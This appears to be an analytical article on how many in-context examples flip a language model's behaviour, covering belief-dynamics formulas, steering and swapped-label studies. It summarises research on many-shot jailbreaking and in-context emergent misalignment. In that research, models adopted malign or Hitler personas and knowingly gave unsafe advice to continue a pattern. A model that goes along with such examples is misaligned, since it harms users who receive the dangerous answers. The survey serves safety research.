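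To calculate the evidence in N examples, Bigelow and colleagues borrow an assumption from research on how people learn rules: a hypothesis loses one unit of log-likelihood for every example answer that contradicts it. All the answers in their prompts fit the persona, so the persona loses nothing and the complement loses N units. At this stage the evidence still grows in proportion to N.

They then discount it. Earlier studies had found that as a prompt gets longer, a model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the next example's answer falls along a power law, towards a floor. The part above the floor is A × n^−d for the nth example, where A is a constant and d is the discount exponent. Adding this up over N examples gives approximately

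A/(1 − d) × N^(1−d)

Bigelow and colleagues divide this total by N to get a discount per example, then multiply the N units of evidence by that discount. The evidence is therefore g × N^(1−d), where the evidence rate g is A/(1 − d). When g is 1 and d is 0.5, the evidence is the square root of N. Four examples provide 2 units and a hundred provide 10, with the hundredth adding only 0.05. Independent examples would give d = 0, so the discount is an empirical addition to Bayes' rule.

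The same steps cover prompts with conflicting examples, because they count contradictions of both hypotheses. If a share q of the examples are supporting, g is multiplied by 2q − 1. The persona experiments don't test this.

### Steering as a shift of the starting point

To make a steering vector, Bigelow and colleagues ran the network on questions followed by the persona's answer, and again on the same questions followed by the opposite answer. They recorded the activations (the numbers a layer passes on) at the last token, averaged them for each set of answers, and took the difference between the two averages. They added m times this vector to the activations at a single layer while the network processed the test prompts. A positive m pushes the network towards the persona and a negative m pushes it away. They chose the layer with the largest effect in pilot runs, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

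They expect a steady effect because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, nearly at right angles to the directions of other concepts. If that is correct, a weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds of the persona, and adding m copies of the persona's direction raises that sum by m times a constant, a, whatever the prompt contains. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result from a simplified mathematical model of a network, in which steering shifts the scores that determine the token probabilities in proportion to the steering strength.

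The complete formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + g·N^(1−d)

and setting it to zero gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/g]^(1/(1−d))

If a·m + b is above zero, the contrary behaviour is the more likely one even with no examples. With no steering and no discount, the formula reduces to −b/g.

Describing steering as a change of prior is partly a choice of words, because the term a·m adds the same amount at every N, and a fixed amount of extra evidence would do the same.

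### Worked numbers

The table gives the flip count with no steering and g = 1, so the first example always adds 1 to the log-odds. Counts are rounded to the nearest whole example.

| Starting odds | Starting log-odds | N* at d = 0 | N* at d = 0.25 | N* at d = 0.5 | N* at d = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | −4.6 | 5 | 8 | 21 | 450 |
| 1 to 1,000 | −6.9 | 7 | 13 | 48 | 2,277 |
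| 1 to 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 14 | 33 | 191 | 36,431 |

Making a behaviour rarer raises the flip count more when the discount is steeper. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 doubles the distance in log-odds, whatever the discount. Without a discount, this doubles the flip count, from 7 to 14. At d = 0.5 it quadruples the count, from 48 to 191, and at d = 0.75 it multiplies it by 16.

Steering works in the same way. A shift that raises the odds of a behaviour tenfold, from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 100, adds 2.3 to the log-odds. At d = 0.5 this lowers the flip count from 48 to 21, whereas without a discount it lowers the count by only two. Opposing examples also raise the flip count more when there is a discount. If a quarter of the examples oppose the behaviour, g is halved, and at d = 0.5 the flip count rises from 48 to 191.

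Errors in the inputs also produce larger errors in the predicted flip count. If an experimenter overestimates the starting distance by 10%, the predicted count is 21% too high at d = 0.5 and 46% too high at d = 0.75. A small error in d matters even more. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, raising d from 0.5 to 0.55 moves the flip from 48 examples to 73.

N* is only the midpoint of the change. For a behaviour starting at odds of 1 to 1,000 with no discount, the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 5 and 9 examples. At d = 0.5, the same rise happens between 22 and 83 examples. It can still look sudden on a graph with a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 22 to 83 is no greater than the distance from 2 to 8.

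A single curve may not be enough to determine b, g and d separately. For example, the behaviour that starts at 0.1%, with g = 1 and d = 0.5, flips at 48 examples. A second behaviour that starts at 3%, with no discount and an evidence rate of 0.072, would flip at the same point and equally steeply. After 100 examples, their probabilities would be 96% and 98%. The curves differ mainly at the start, where the probabilities are small and hard to tell apart on a graph. Yet if further training made both starting probabilities a thousand times smaller, the first behaviour would flip at 191 examples and the second at 143.

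Varying the steering strength helps separate the parameters. According to the formula, N* raised to the power 1 − d falls linearly as steering gets stronger. Only one value of d gives a straight line, so measuring flip counts at several steering strengths can reveal a discount that a single curve would leave uncertain.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, which covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, up to 128, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples.

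Each fit used 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts, and had only four adjustable numbers (a, b, g and d). The researchers fitted these separately for each persona and each language model. The models often adopted the persona early and then stayed near 100%, so the researchers gave less weight to the points on that long plateau.

To check the predictions, the researchers left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing curves. They did this for three small chat models. The predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B, and at 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The predicted and measured crossing points correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma, and at 0.91 for Qwen.

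These are good results for a formula with four parameters, especially since getting the interaction between steering and examples wrong would misplace the crossing points. But the correlation of 0.97 only shows that the predicted and measured flip counts rise and fall together, and it would be the same if every prediction were twice as high as it should be. An error that large is unlikely, because the predicted boundaries follow the measured ones when the researchers plot them together.

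The test is also easier than "held-out data" may suggest, because most of the omitted steering strengths lay between others that the formula had been fitted to, for the same persona and the same range of examples. The experiment therefore shows that the formula can fill in the effect of a missing steering strength, but not that one could fit it to psychopathy and predict narcissism, or fit it to 16 examples and predict what happens at 128.

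Narcissism shows why the number of examples would be difficult to predict for a new persona. Llama-3.1-8B needed more examples to adopt it than the other four personas, and steering at small strengths also had less effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism questions provide a weaker signal of the persona. That would mean lower values of both g and a in the formula, but the researchers learned this only by running the experiment.

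### Other tasks and a larger model

The researchers also tried personas that the model already favoured, such as someone interested in science or music. For these personas b is higher, but the curves should otherwise have the same form. The correlation was 0.87, noticeably lower than for the improbable personas.

In a different test, a model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The examples rotated the labels, so each one took on the meaning of another. This task has no persona, and the steering vector came from the difference between the normal labels and the rotated ones. The formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.96, but the model needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas.

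With three labels, the log-odds reach zero at N*, where the rotated label has a probability of 50%, equal to the other two combined. But it can become the most probable label at just over a third, so software that always picks the top label could show a flip before N*.

Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large as the main model, began to match the personas after only a few examples. The formula still fitted, with a correlation of 0.98. A larger model could flip sooner because it starts closer to the persona or because it gets more evidence from each example, and the flip count alone doesn't show which. The check covered only one larger model, which is itself much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

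Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, applied the formula to a task without questions or answers. They gave a version of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training long sequences of nouns. Each sequence was a random walk through 16 words linked in either a 4×4 grid or a ring, so every word was a neighbour of the one before. They counted N in tokens and measured how often the model predicted a valid neighbour. They also added a floor and a ceiling to the curve, which puts the crossing point halfway between the two instead of at 50%.

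Their main change was to make b, the starting log-odds, depend on the complexity of the hypothesis. Listing the grid's links takes 96 bits and listing the ring's takes 64, and the fitted b was lower for the grid. If this holds generally, a contrary behaviour that is complicated to describe should take more examples to bring out than a simple one. The evidence so far is thin because, with only two structures, any difference in the right direction looks like a penalty for complexity. In one of the two vocabulary conditions, the fitted b also reached the lowest value the researchers had allowed.

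Kowalyshyn and colleagues also mixed stretches of grid and ring text in one sequence. The grid's crossing point came later as the share of ring text rose, which they take as evidence against simple copying. But a network that only copied word pairs would also cross later, because a sequence with more ring text must be longer to contain the same number of grid pairs. Their own formula produces the delay by replacing N with the number of tokens that come from the grid.

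This treats conflicting evidence differently from the factor 2q − 1. In the grid formula, ring text takes up space but doesn't count against the grid. For the behaviour that flips at 48 examples with d = 0.5, the formula predicts a flip at 64 examples if a quarter of them are opposing. If opposing examples subtract, as they do in 2q − 1, the flip would come at 191. When supporting and opposing examples are equal in number, the grid formula predicts a flip at 95 examples, while subtraction predicts no flip. A persona experiment with mixed examples could easily distinguish the two.

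### Where the prediction stops working

Steering shifts the log-odds steadily only within a limited range of strengths m. The S-shaped response held for m between −3 and 3 for the three malign personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. At much larger strengths, the probability of the persona's answer went to 50% even with many examples in the prompt, as if the network could no longer process the question. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the personas nonlinearly, or that their method may have failed to find the right vector. Without a working vector, the term a·m can't be used, although the rest of the formula could still apply.

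Fitting averages causes a different problem. If half of the prompts give the persona a probability of 5% and the other half give it 95%, the average is 50%, even though no prompt is near its own crossing point. When prompts flip after different numbers of examples, the average curve rises more gradually than the individual curves, so some of the variation between prompts would show up in the fit as a smaller starting distance or a larger discount. N* describes a population of prompts, so predicting whether a particular conversation will flip also requires knowing the spread around N*.

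The model also allows only two hypotheses, a persona and everything else, and a single evidence rate. This suits a prompt that repeats one kind of question up to 128 times. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary narrative. After each sentence of a story, they asked a model to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening and disgusting the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. In one story, happiness dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The researchers think Bayesian updating can explain such changes, but they did not try to fit an equation for how evidence accumulates, because the amount varies enormously with the text. Instead, they mapped the path of the ratings through a space of related emotions.

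## How many examples did it take in experiments?

The flip-count formula needs a starting point, an evidence rate and a discount. So far, researchers can find these only by running the experiment whose result they want to predict, so measured counts are more useful than predicted ones. Researchers have measured counts for behaviours that training opposes to very different degrees, from counting the legs in an edited photograph to giving dangerous advice.

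### Expectations about pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often rely on what is normally true instead of what the image shows. When asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock, they often answer two, because peacocks normally have two legs. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples correct this kind of mistake. Each example was another image with a question and the right answer. Where possible, half of the images contradicted normal expectations and every answer was equally common.

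Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model in the main experiment, by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradicted expectations, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary images. This gap suggests that the examples did more than teach the model how to format its answers, which should have helped about equally on both kinds of image. Smaller versions of the model gained less, and one with 8 billion parameters got 11.5 points worse at judging which way objects faced in the contradictory images. The larger versions were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

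The model's training biases it only mildly against these answers, because it also learned to use images during training. Wang and colleagues describe the answer as an average over different ways of answering, such as recalling a typical fact or inspecting the image, with weights that depend on the examples. This has the same form as Xie and colleagues' average over concepts. It also helps explain why the two largest models got 6 to 7 points worse at counting legs on ordinary images. A model that stops relying on learned facts about peacocks has to count the legs in the image, which these models don't do very well.

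### Labels with swapped meanings

Flipped-label experiments set up a more direct conflict. They label positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive in the examples, then test whether the model does the same with a new review. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* used 16 examples per label, or 32 for a task with two labels. Judged by the normal labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the swapped labels up to 77.5% of the time. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for PaLM, a family of Google models, but never fell below chance for Flan-PaLM, the same family with extra training on instructions.

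The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no trained meaning to overcome. Large models did almost as well as with normal labels. On one task, text-curie-001 did 74 points better with meaningless labels than with swapped ones, so most of its difficulty came from the conflict with training, not from learning new labels. On a task with the labels "subjective" and "objective", however, even small models tended to follow the swap, and the researchers could not explain why.

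They concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) disagrees. It tested Llama and Falcon models with every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the context window, and found that small models do change their predictions. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because accuracy changes only when a different label becomes the most probable, whereas Kossen and colleagues also tracked the probabilities. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) supports their finding, since it showed that models with just over a billion parameters also learned swapped labels. Some of these were state-space models, which compress the text into a fixed-size state as LSTMs do, and their learning curves looked much like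 those of transformers.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* takes the opposite view, stating in its subtitle that small models cannot flip their labels. Its main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero over thousands of predictions. But an answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the swapped one. The two always differ, so even a model that followed the swapped labels perfectly would score zero.

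In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly without examples. After eight examples with swapped labels, it gave the swapped label 52.6% of the time, so the log-odds of that label rose from −2.2 to 0.1. The flip count was therefore about eight.

But a model guessing at random would also give the swapped label half the time. Equal odds can mean the model has stopped using the old rule without adopting the new one. Something like this seems to have happened when it sorted news stories by topic. Eight examples reduced its accuracy from 76.0% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers followed the swapped labels. The remaining 35.3% were wrong under both rules.

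Eight examples may be too few. On film reviews the model lost 5 to 10 points of accuracy after one example and more than 40 after eight, with no sign of levelling off. Agarwal and colleagues used far longer prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites their paper as showing that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples, while *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites it as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases. Both could be accurate if the outcome depends on model size.

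Model size alone doesn't determine whether a model follows the examples, however. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that Gemma-2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, performed badly when the examples in the prompt swapped Yes and No in a puzzle about following directions. Training the model's weights on the same kind of examples worked much better, and adding a sentence saying that all the answers were reversed improved the results further.

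### Can an accumulator stop short of 100%?

Kossen and colleagues found that predictions on swapped labels improved for a while and then levelled off. The models remained less certain than they were with normal labels, even with the longest prompts that would fit. Telling the models about the swap helped at first but eventually made no difference. The researchers concluded that examples can't overcome the lasting effect of preferences from pretraining.

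Some of their results fit an accumulation model well. The models learned normal labels fastest, arbitrary labels such as A and B more slowly, and swapped labels most slowly, as expected if the log-odds start above zero, at zero and below zero respectively. The plateau is harder to explain, because as long as the discount exponent d is below 1, the term g × N^(1−d) grows without limit and the probability should approach 100% from any starting point.

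The curve may still be rising, but too slowly to notice. With g = 1 and d = 0.75, a behaviour that starts at 10% has a probability of 45% after 16 examples, 55% after 32 and 65% after 64. On a graph that ends at 64 examples, it could seem to be levelling off, although it would reach 86% at 256. Plotting the log-odds against the logarithm of N would help to distinguish a slow rise from a true plateau.

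A second possibility is that the model has fully adopted the new rule but applies it badly. To give a swapped label, the model has to work out the sentiment and then reverse it in one forward pass. If it makes a mistake 15% of the time, its accuracy will level off at 85% however much evidence it receives. The leg-counting results show this kind of limit, because examples can get a model to count without making it good at counting.

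Even if the limit is one of skill, models can learn new labels from a prompt. Kossen and colleagues gave models private messages that two of the researchers had written to each other, and asked which of the two wrote each message. The answers could not have been in the training data, yet nearly all the models did better than chance.

The plateau therefore refutes the simplest formula, in which the probability of an answer always climbs to 100%, but it doesn't refute accumulation itself. Adding a ceiling to the curve, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues did for their word sequences, would make it fit, but it would also add another adjustable number, and the theory would have to explain why swapped labels have a lower ceiling than normal ones. The evidence is also old, since Kossen and colleagues tested models from 2023, and none of those models had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

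### A sudden drop

Liu found a sudden drop, whereas Kossen and colleagues found a plateau. Liu gave models without chat training eight short examples, each labelled "dog" or "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Qwen3-8B preferred "dog" for 86% of the descriptions when the labels were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were "cat". Liu suggests that the model's belief crosses a commitment threshold at that point instead of changing smoothly.

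A smooth accumulator can produce the same drop. Suppose one hypothesis is that 99% of labels are "cat", and the other is that both labels are equally common. Each "cat" adds ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.7, to the log-odds of the first hypothesis, and each "dog" subtracts 3.9. Changing the eighth label to "cat" removes the only "dog" and so raises the log-odds by 4.6, enough to take a probability of 58% to over 99%.

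Liu also replaced the labels with five nonsense words in random order. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with Bayesian accounts because a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. But the examples do show which words count as answers. A learner that considers the hypothesis "answers come from this odd list" would quickly favour it, so the result is a problem only for accounts that exclude such hypotheses.

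### Harmful answers that spread

Safety training opposes some behaviours much more strongly. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) found that 5 examples had no effect on a 2023 model's refusal to give harmful answers, whereas 256 had a consistent effect. The change could have begun anywhere in that fifty-fold range, and the model is now three years old.

More recent experiments test whether bad examples on one subject affect answers on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model's weights on insecure computer code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, but putting up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt did not. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026), Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues gave 11 newer models examples of bad advice about medicine, money or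 extreme sports, then asked them questions on other subjects. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human values.

Without examples, the judge flagged a single answer, which was fairly innocuous. With 16 examples, the misalignment rate ranged from zero for two Qwen models to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro. Common misconceptions, such as the belief that red enrages bulls, had a similar effect even though they contained no harmful advice. With these, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24%, and misaligned answers appeared after as few as two examples. The larger model in a family usually had the higher rate.

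None of these rates reached 50%, so there is no flip count to report. The rates are also averages, so some questions may have flipped every time and others never.

Adding examples did not always increase the rate. It rose between 2 and 32 examples in Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, the two models that the researchers tested over that range. But the two Gemini 2.5 models averaged about 11% with 16 examples of bad advice and about 6% with 64. Unless the two experiments differed in some other way, this drop is hard to reconcile with evidence that keeps accumulating.

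Insecure code again did not produce the effect being tested, this time with 64 examples and four models. Afonin and colleagues think the examples looked too different from the questions. Qwen3 Max answered a request for help with a hangover by writing a computer program, so the examples had changed its behaviour, but towards writing code.

### True and false examples together

Afonin and colleagues also mixed common misconceptions with true answers, which tests how conflicting examples combine. For Gemini 3 Pro, the misalignment rate was 1.6% when half of the 16 answers were false, 7.9% when three-quarters were and 24.2% when all were. In log-odds, these rates are −4.1, −2.5 and −1.1. The steps are roughly equal, as they should be if the evidence from each example adds together. When fewer than half the answers were false, the rate hardly changed, though these estimates are imprecise because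 there were so few misaligned answers.

When half the example answers are true and half are false, the factor 2q − 1 is zero. If true answers cancelled false ones, the models should then have behaved as they did with no examples, when they almost never gave misaligned answers. Instead, the four models in this test gave misaligned answers 0.7% to 2.5% of the time. The formula that Kowalyshyn and colleagues used for word sequences fits this result better, because in it opposing material takes up space without subtracting anything.

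Bayes' rule can explain the asymmetry without a new formula, because a conspiracy theorist still answers many questions correctly. Suppose a conspiracy theorist gives the true answer half the time and an ordinary assistant gives it 95% of the time. A false answer then adds ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3, to the log odds that the speaker is the conspiracy theorist, while a true one subtracts only 0.6. Equal numbers of true and false answers therefore still favour the conspiracy theorist.

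Instructions could outweigh many examples. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to prioritise safety cut its rate from 24.2% to 1.2%, a change of 3.3 in log-odds, which is slightly more than the effect of making half of the examples true. Telling it to prioritise the context raised the rate to 41.2%, but the same instruction made no difference to Grok 4.

Some models write out their reasoning before answering. Of 264 pieces of reasoning that preceded misaligned answers, 67% contained words such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". In several, the model wrote that the advice was unsafe, then gave it anyway to continue the pattern. The examples seem to have changed the models' view of what kind of answer the prompt called for more than their view of what was harmful.

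### From harmless facts to a whole persona

A model can adopt a persona even when every example is true and harmless. For *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, written as first-person answers, none of which identified him on its own. They then asked for details such as the speaker's name and birthplace. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time after about six facts and nearly always after 15. The belief-dynamics formula fitted this increase well.

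The effect spread to questions unrelated to biography. GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to five of them, on subjects such as gender roles and ruling the world, for alignment with human values. The average fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53 according to the researchers' summary, though they also report 20 to 30 for prompts with 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell only to about 74.

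Which model changed more easily depended on the persona, so a single measure of each model's resistance could not explain the results. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona more than Llama did, levelling off at about 90% on the identity questions and keeping an alignment score of 70 to 80. But when the examples came from the villainous version of the Terminator, a film character, GPT-4.1 answered as the villain about 44% of the time after a single example, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32.

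A reader who tried to reproduce the experiment found that Llama often recognised the setup. Given 15 facts, it said that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile, and it described that person's likely views without adopting them. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too and that persona adoption from examples is "largely role-play". They argue that the model still takes on the persona's behaviour, but their reply changes how to interpret the curve, because the evidence may favour the hypothesis that the user wants a performance over the hypothesis that the speaker is this person.

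In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ask the related question of whether role-play changes only a model's output or also its internal representation of what is true. For example, a model playing Darwin in 1882 will deny all knowledge of DNA, but counting such flipped answers would not show whether its internal representation had changed too.

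### The counts side by side

The behaviours in the table are ordered roughly by how strongly training opposes them, from weakest to strongest. The order is a matter of judgement, because few of the studies measured starting odds.

| Study and year | Model | New behaviour | Examples tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-VL 235B | Trusting an image over expectations | 0–32 | Correct answers up 27 points at 16 |
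| *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, 2023 | text-davinci-002 | Following swapped labels | 32 | Up to 77.5% |
| *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, 2023 | Flan-PaLM | Following swapped labels | 32 | No better than chance |
| Kossen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama and Falcon models | Following swapped labels | 0 to the context limit | Above chance, then a plateau |
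| *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following swapped labels on film reviews | 1–8 | 53% at 8 |
| Berczi and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | Identifying as Hitler | Up to 32 | 50% at about 6, nearly 100% at 15 |
| Bigelow and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Answering as a malign persona | 0–128 | Close to 100% |
| Afonin and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Misaligned answers after common misconceptions | 2–32 | 24% at 16 |
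| Afonin and colleagues, 2026 | Two Gemini and two Qwen models | Misaligned answers after bad advice on another subject | 64 | 0% to 17% |
| Betley and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Up to 256 | None |
| Anil and colleagues, 2024 | A 2023 model | Harmful answers despite safety training | 5–256 | No effect at 5, consistent effect at 256 |

The results don't get steadily weaker down the table, as they should if starting odds alone determined the count. Llama answered as Hitler after six facts, but Flan-PaLM still didn't swap two words after 32 examples. The models and measurements differ too much for exact comparisons, but a contrast this large needs an explanation.

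Biographical facts can be very strong evidence. If each fact is a hundred times as probable for one person as for the default assistant, six independent facts multiply the odds by a trillion. But swapped labels should be strong evidence too. A label that is 19 times as probable under the swapped rule adds 2.9 to the log-odds, and 32 such labels should overwhelm any plausible starting preference. Some models still don't flip, which suggests that they have trouble representing or applying the swapped rule. Pretraining text contains a great deal about Hitler and very little in which "positive" consistently means "negative".

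### Which persona wins

When there are only two hypotheses, evidence against the default is evidence for the other, but when there are more, each example favours every persona that would have produced it. The log-odds between any two personas still change by the sum of their log-likelihood ratios, which stays at zero if both fit the examples equally well. The examples can therefore override the default assistant without determining which of the two personas replaces it.

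Suppose the starting probabilities are 99.9% for the assistant, 0.09% for a famous person and 0.01% for an obscure person with a similar life. Each fact is ten times as probable for either person as for the assistant. After six facts, the probabilities are about 0.1% for the assistant, 90% for the famous person and 10% for the obscure person. Another hundred such facts would leave the last two figures almost unchanged, and only a fact that distinguished the two people could change them much.

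This is another way for an accumulator to level off below 100%. GPT-4.1's plateau at about 90% is consistent with this, although occasional refusals or judging errors could also produce it. The Terminator result also makes sense if that character's starting odds are higher in GPT-4.1 than in Llama.

The same reasoning helps explain why the kind of falsehood matters. Afonin and colleagues measured a misalignment rate of 33% in Gemini 3 Pro with 16 examples of conspiracy theories, compared with 3% for logical absurdities. Someone who denies that all positive numbers are positive might be joking, confused or playing a word game, and few such people would give dangerous advice. A narrower group of people would assert conspiracy theories, and their other answers are more likely to be bad.

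Some sets of facts produced no persona. Berczi and colleagues tried up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. The researchers suggest that examples need to point to a coherent character that is well represented in the pretraining data. A competing hypothesis may also explain the examples. Someone who wants to know about birds would be expected to ask a list of questions about them, and that hypothesis starts out far more probable than any unusual persona.

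Hypotheses can also be conditional. Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers and put a formatting marker on only one kind. The model then answered as Hitler or stayed close to the ordinary assistant, depending on whether the final question had the marker. If all the examples had counted toward a single total, the model would have answered the same way both times. It behaved as if it had kept separate totals for marked and unmarked text, or had adopted a rule that covered both.

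The starting odds depend partly on pretraining data. According to the Persona Selection Model, a theory summarised in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), post-training refines and brings out one persona, whose character then largely explains the model's behaviour. The theory doesn't predict how coherent a newly induced persona will be. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the source of malign personas. They identified internal features that made four models misaligned, then searched a million web documents for related text. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

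That makes it plausible that villains have appreciable starting odds, but it doesn't show what the odds are. Berczi and colleagues infer the odds from which personas appear, so they can't also use the odds to explain why those personas appeared. To avoid this circularity, an experimenter could estimate the odds of several personas from the answers a model gives when it has seen no examples, choose facts that fit all of those personas equally well, and predict which one the model would adopt.

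## Does each further example add the same amount of evidence?

A behaviour that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and gains 1 in log-odds from its first example flips after 7 examples if every later example adds as much. If later examples add less, with a discount exponent of 0.75, it flips after 2,277. Little else in the flip-count formula changes the count this much, and the curves that researchers have fitted to many-shot experiments give different values for the exponent.

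### What the curves imply

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, described their results with a power law for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the answer that the examples support:

NLL = C × n^(−s) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the scale, s sets how fast the NLL falls, and K is its floor. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Anil and colleagues found that the curves for malign personas became straight with enough examples in all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The curves for six tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws. The researchers take this as some evidence that the same mechanism produces both patterns.

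When the only answers are Yes and No, the NLL is easy to convert to log-odds. An NLL of 0.69 means a probability of 50%, and a small NLL is almost equal to the probability of the other answer. If the NLL has no floor, then when it is small, the log-odds rise by s × ln 2 each time the number of examples doubles, so going from 100 examples to 200 adds the same amount as going from 50 to 100.

The NLL of a long written answer covers every word of one particular text and can run into the hundreds, so no single value marks a flip. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) also reports that this kind of loss is a limited guide to how well a model performs the task.

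The power law can't describe a prompt without examples, because it gives an infinite NLL at n = 0. Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded version, C × (1 + n/n₀)^(−s) + K, which is finite at n = 0. Arora and colleagues added a logistic curve in the logarithm of n, C/(1 + (n/n₀)^s) + K, which is nearly the same formula. Both approach the ordinary power law once n is much larger than n₀, so they imply that the effect of each further example shrinks in the same way.

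In their 2024 paper, which they later revised, Arora and colleagues also derived a law from Bayes' rule. Suppose that one task would produce each answer in the prompt with probability p₊ and that its rivals would produce it with probability p₋. Each example multiplies a task's weight by the probability that the task gave to that example. After n examples, the starting weights w₊ and w₋ have become w₊ × p₊^n and w₋ × p₋^n. The probability of the next answer is the average of p₊ and p₋ under these new weights. Adding an efficiency factor E gives

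probability = (w₊ × p₊^(En+1) + w₋ × p₋^(En+1)) / (w₊ × p₊^(En) + w₋ × p₋^(En))

Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds between the tasks, which after n examples are ln(w₊/w₋) + En × ln(p₊/p₋). The researchers fit E to the data because an example can span many tokens, and some examples are more informative than others. The probability of the answer levels off at p₊, which can be below 100%.

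The belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which evidence grows as N^(1−d), lies between the two.

| Curve | Log-odds after N examples | What the 100th example adds, relative to the 10th |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian law | b + ℓN | 100% |
| Belief dynamics with d = 0.5 | b + g√N | 31% |
| Power law with no floor, at low NLL | s ln N − ln C | 10% |

### Where the curves part

With b = −6.9, g = 1 and d = 0.5, the belief-dynamics formula gives an NLL of 0.68 at 48 examples and 0.044 at 100. The next table compares this curve with two others that pass through the same two points: a power law with no floor, and a curve on which each example adds 0.059 to the log-odds.

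| Examples | NLL, belief dynamics | NLL, power law | NLL, constant evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2.95 | 41 | 2.01 |
| 48 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

At 200 examples, the NLL under the power law is more than four times the belief-dynamics value, and the NLL under constant evidence is about a sixth of it. But all three correspond to probabilities above 99.6%, which look the same on a graph with a linear axis. To test whether later examples add less evidence, an experimenter has to plot the NLL on a logarithmic axis or look at short prompts, where the probabilities differ visibly.

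On logarithmic axes, the belief-dynamics curve keeps getting steeper. Its slope is about −5 at 100 examples and −7 at 200, whereas a power law with no floor has a constant slope. Bigelow and colleagues introduced their discount to account for the power law in earlier studies, but their formula does not reproduce it. Both teams used persona questions from the same collection, so a difference in questions is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

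The two results might differ because the papers averaged different quantities. Anil and colleagues averaged the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over questions, while Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probability. Suppose that 99 questions out of 100 have an NLL of 0.0007 and one has a probability of 50%. The average probability is 99.4%, which looks like complete adoption of the persona. The average NLL is 0.0076, about eleven times the value for a typical question, and nearly all of it comes from the one question still at 50%.

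### How well each law fits

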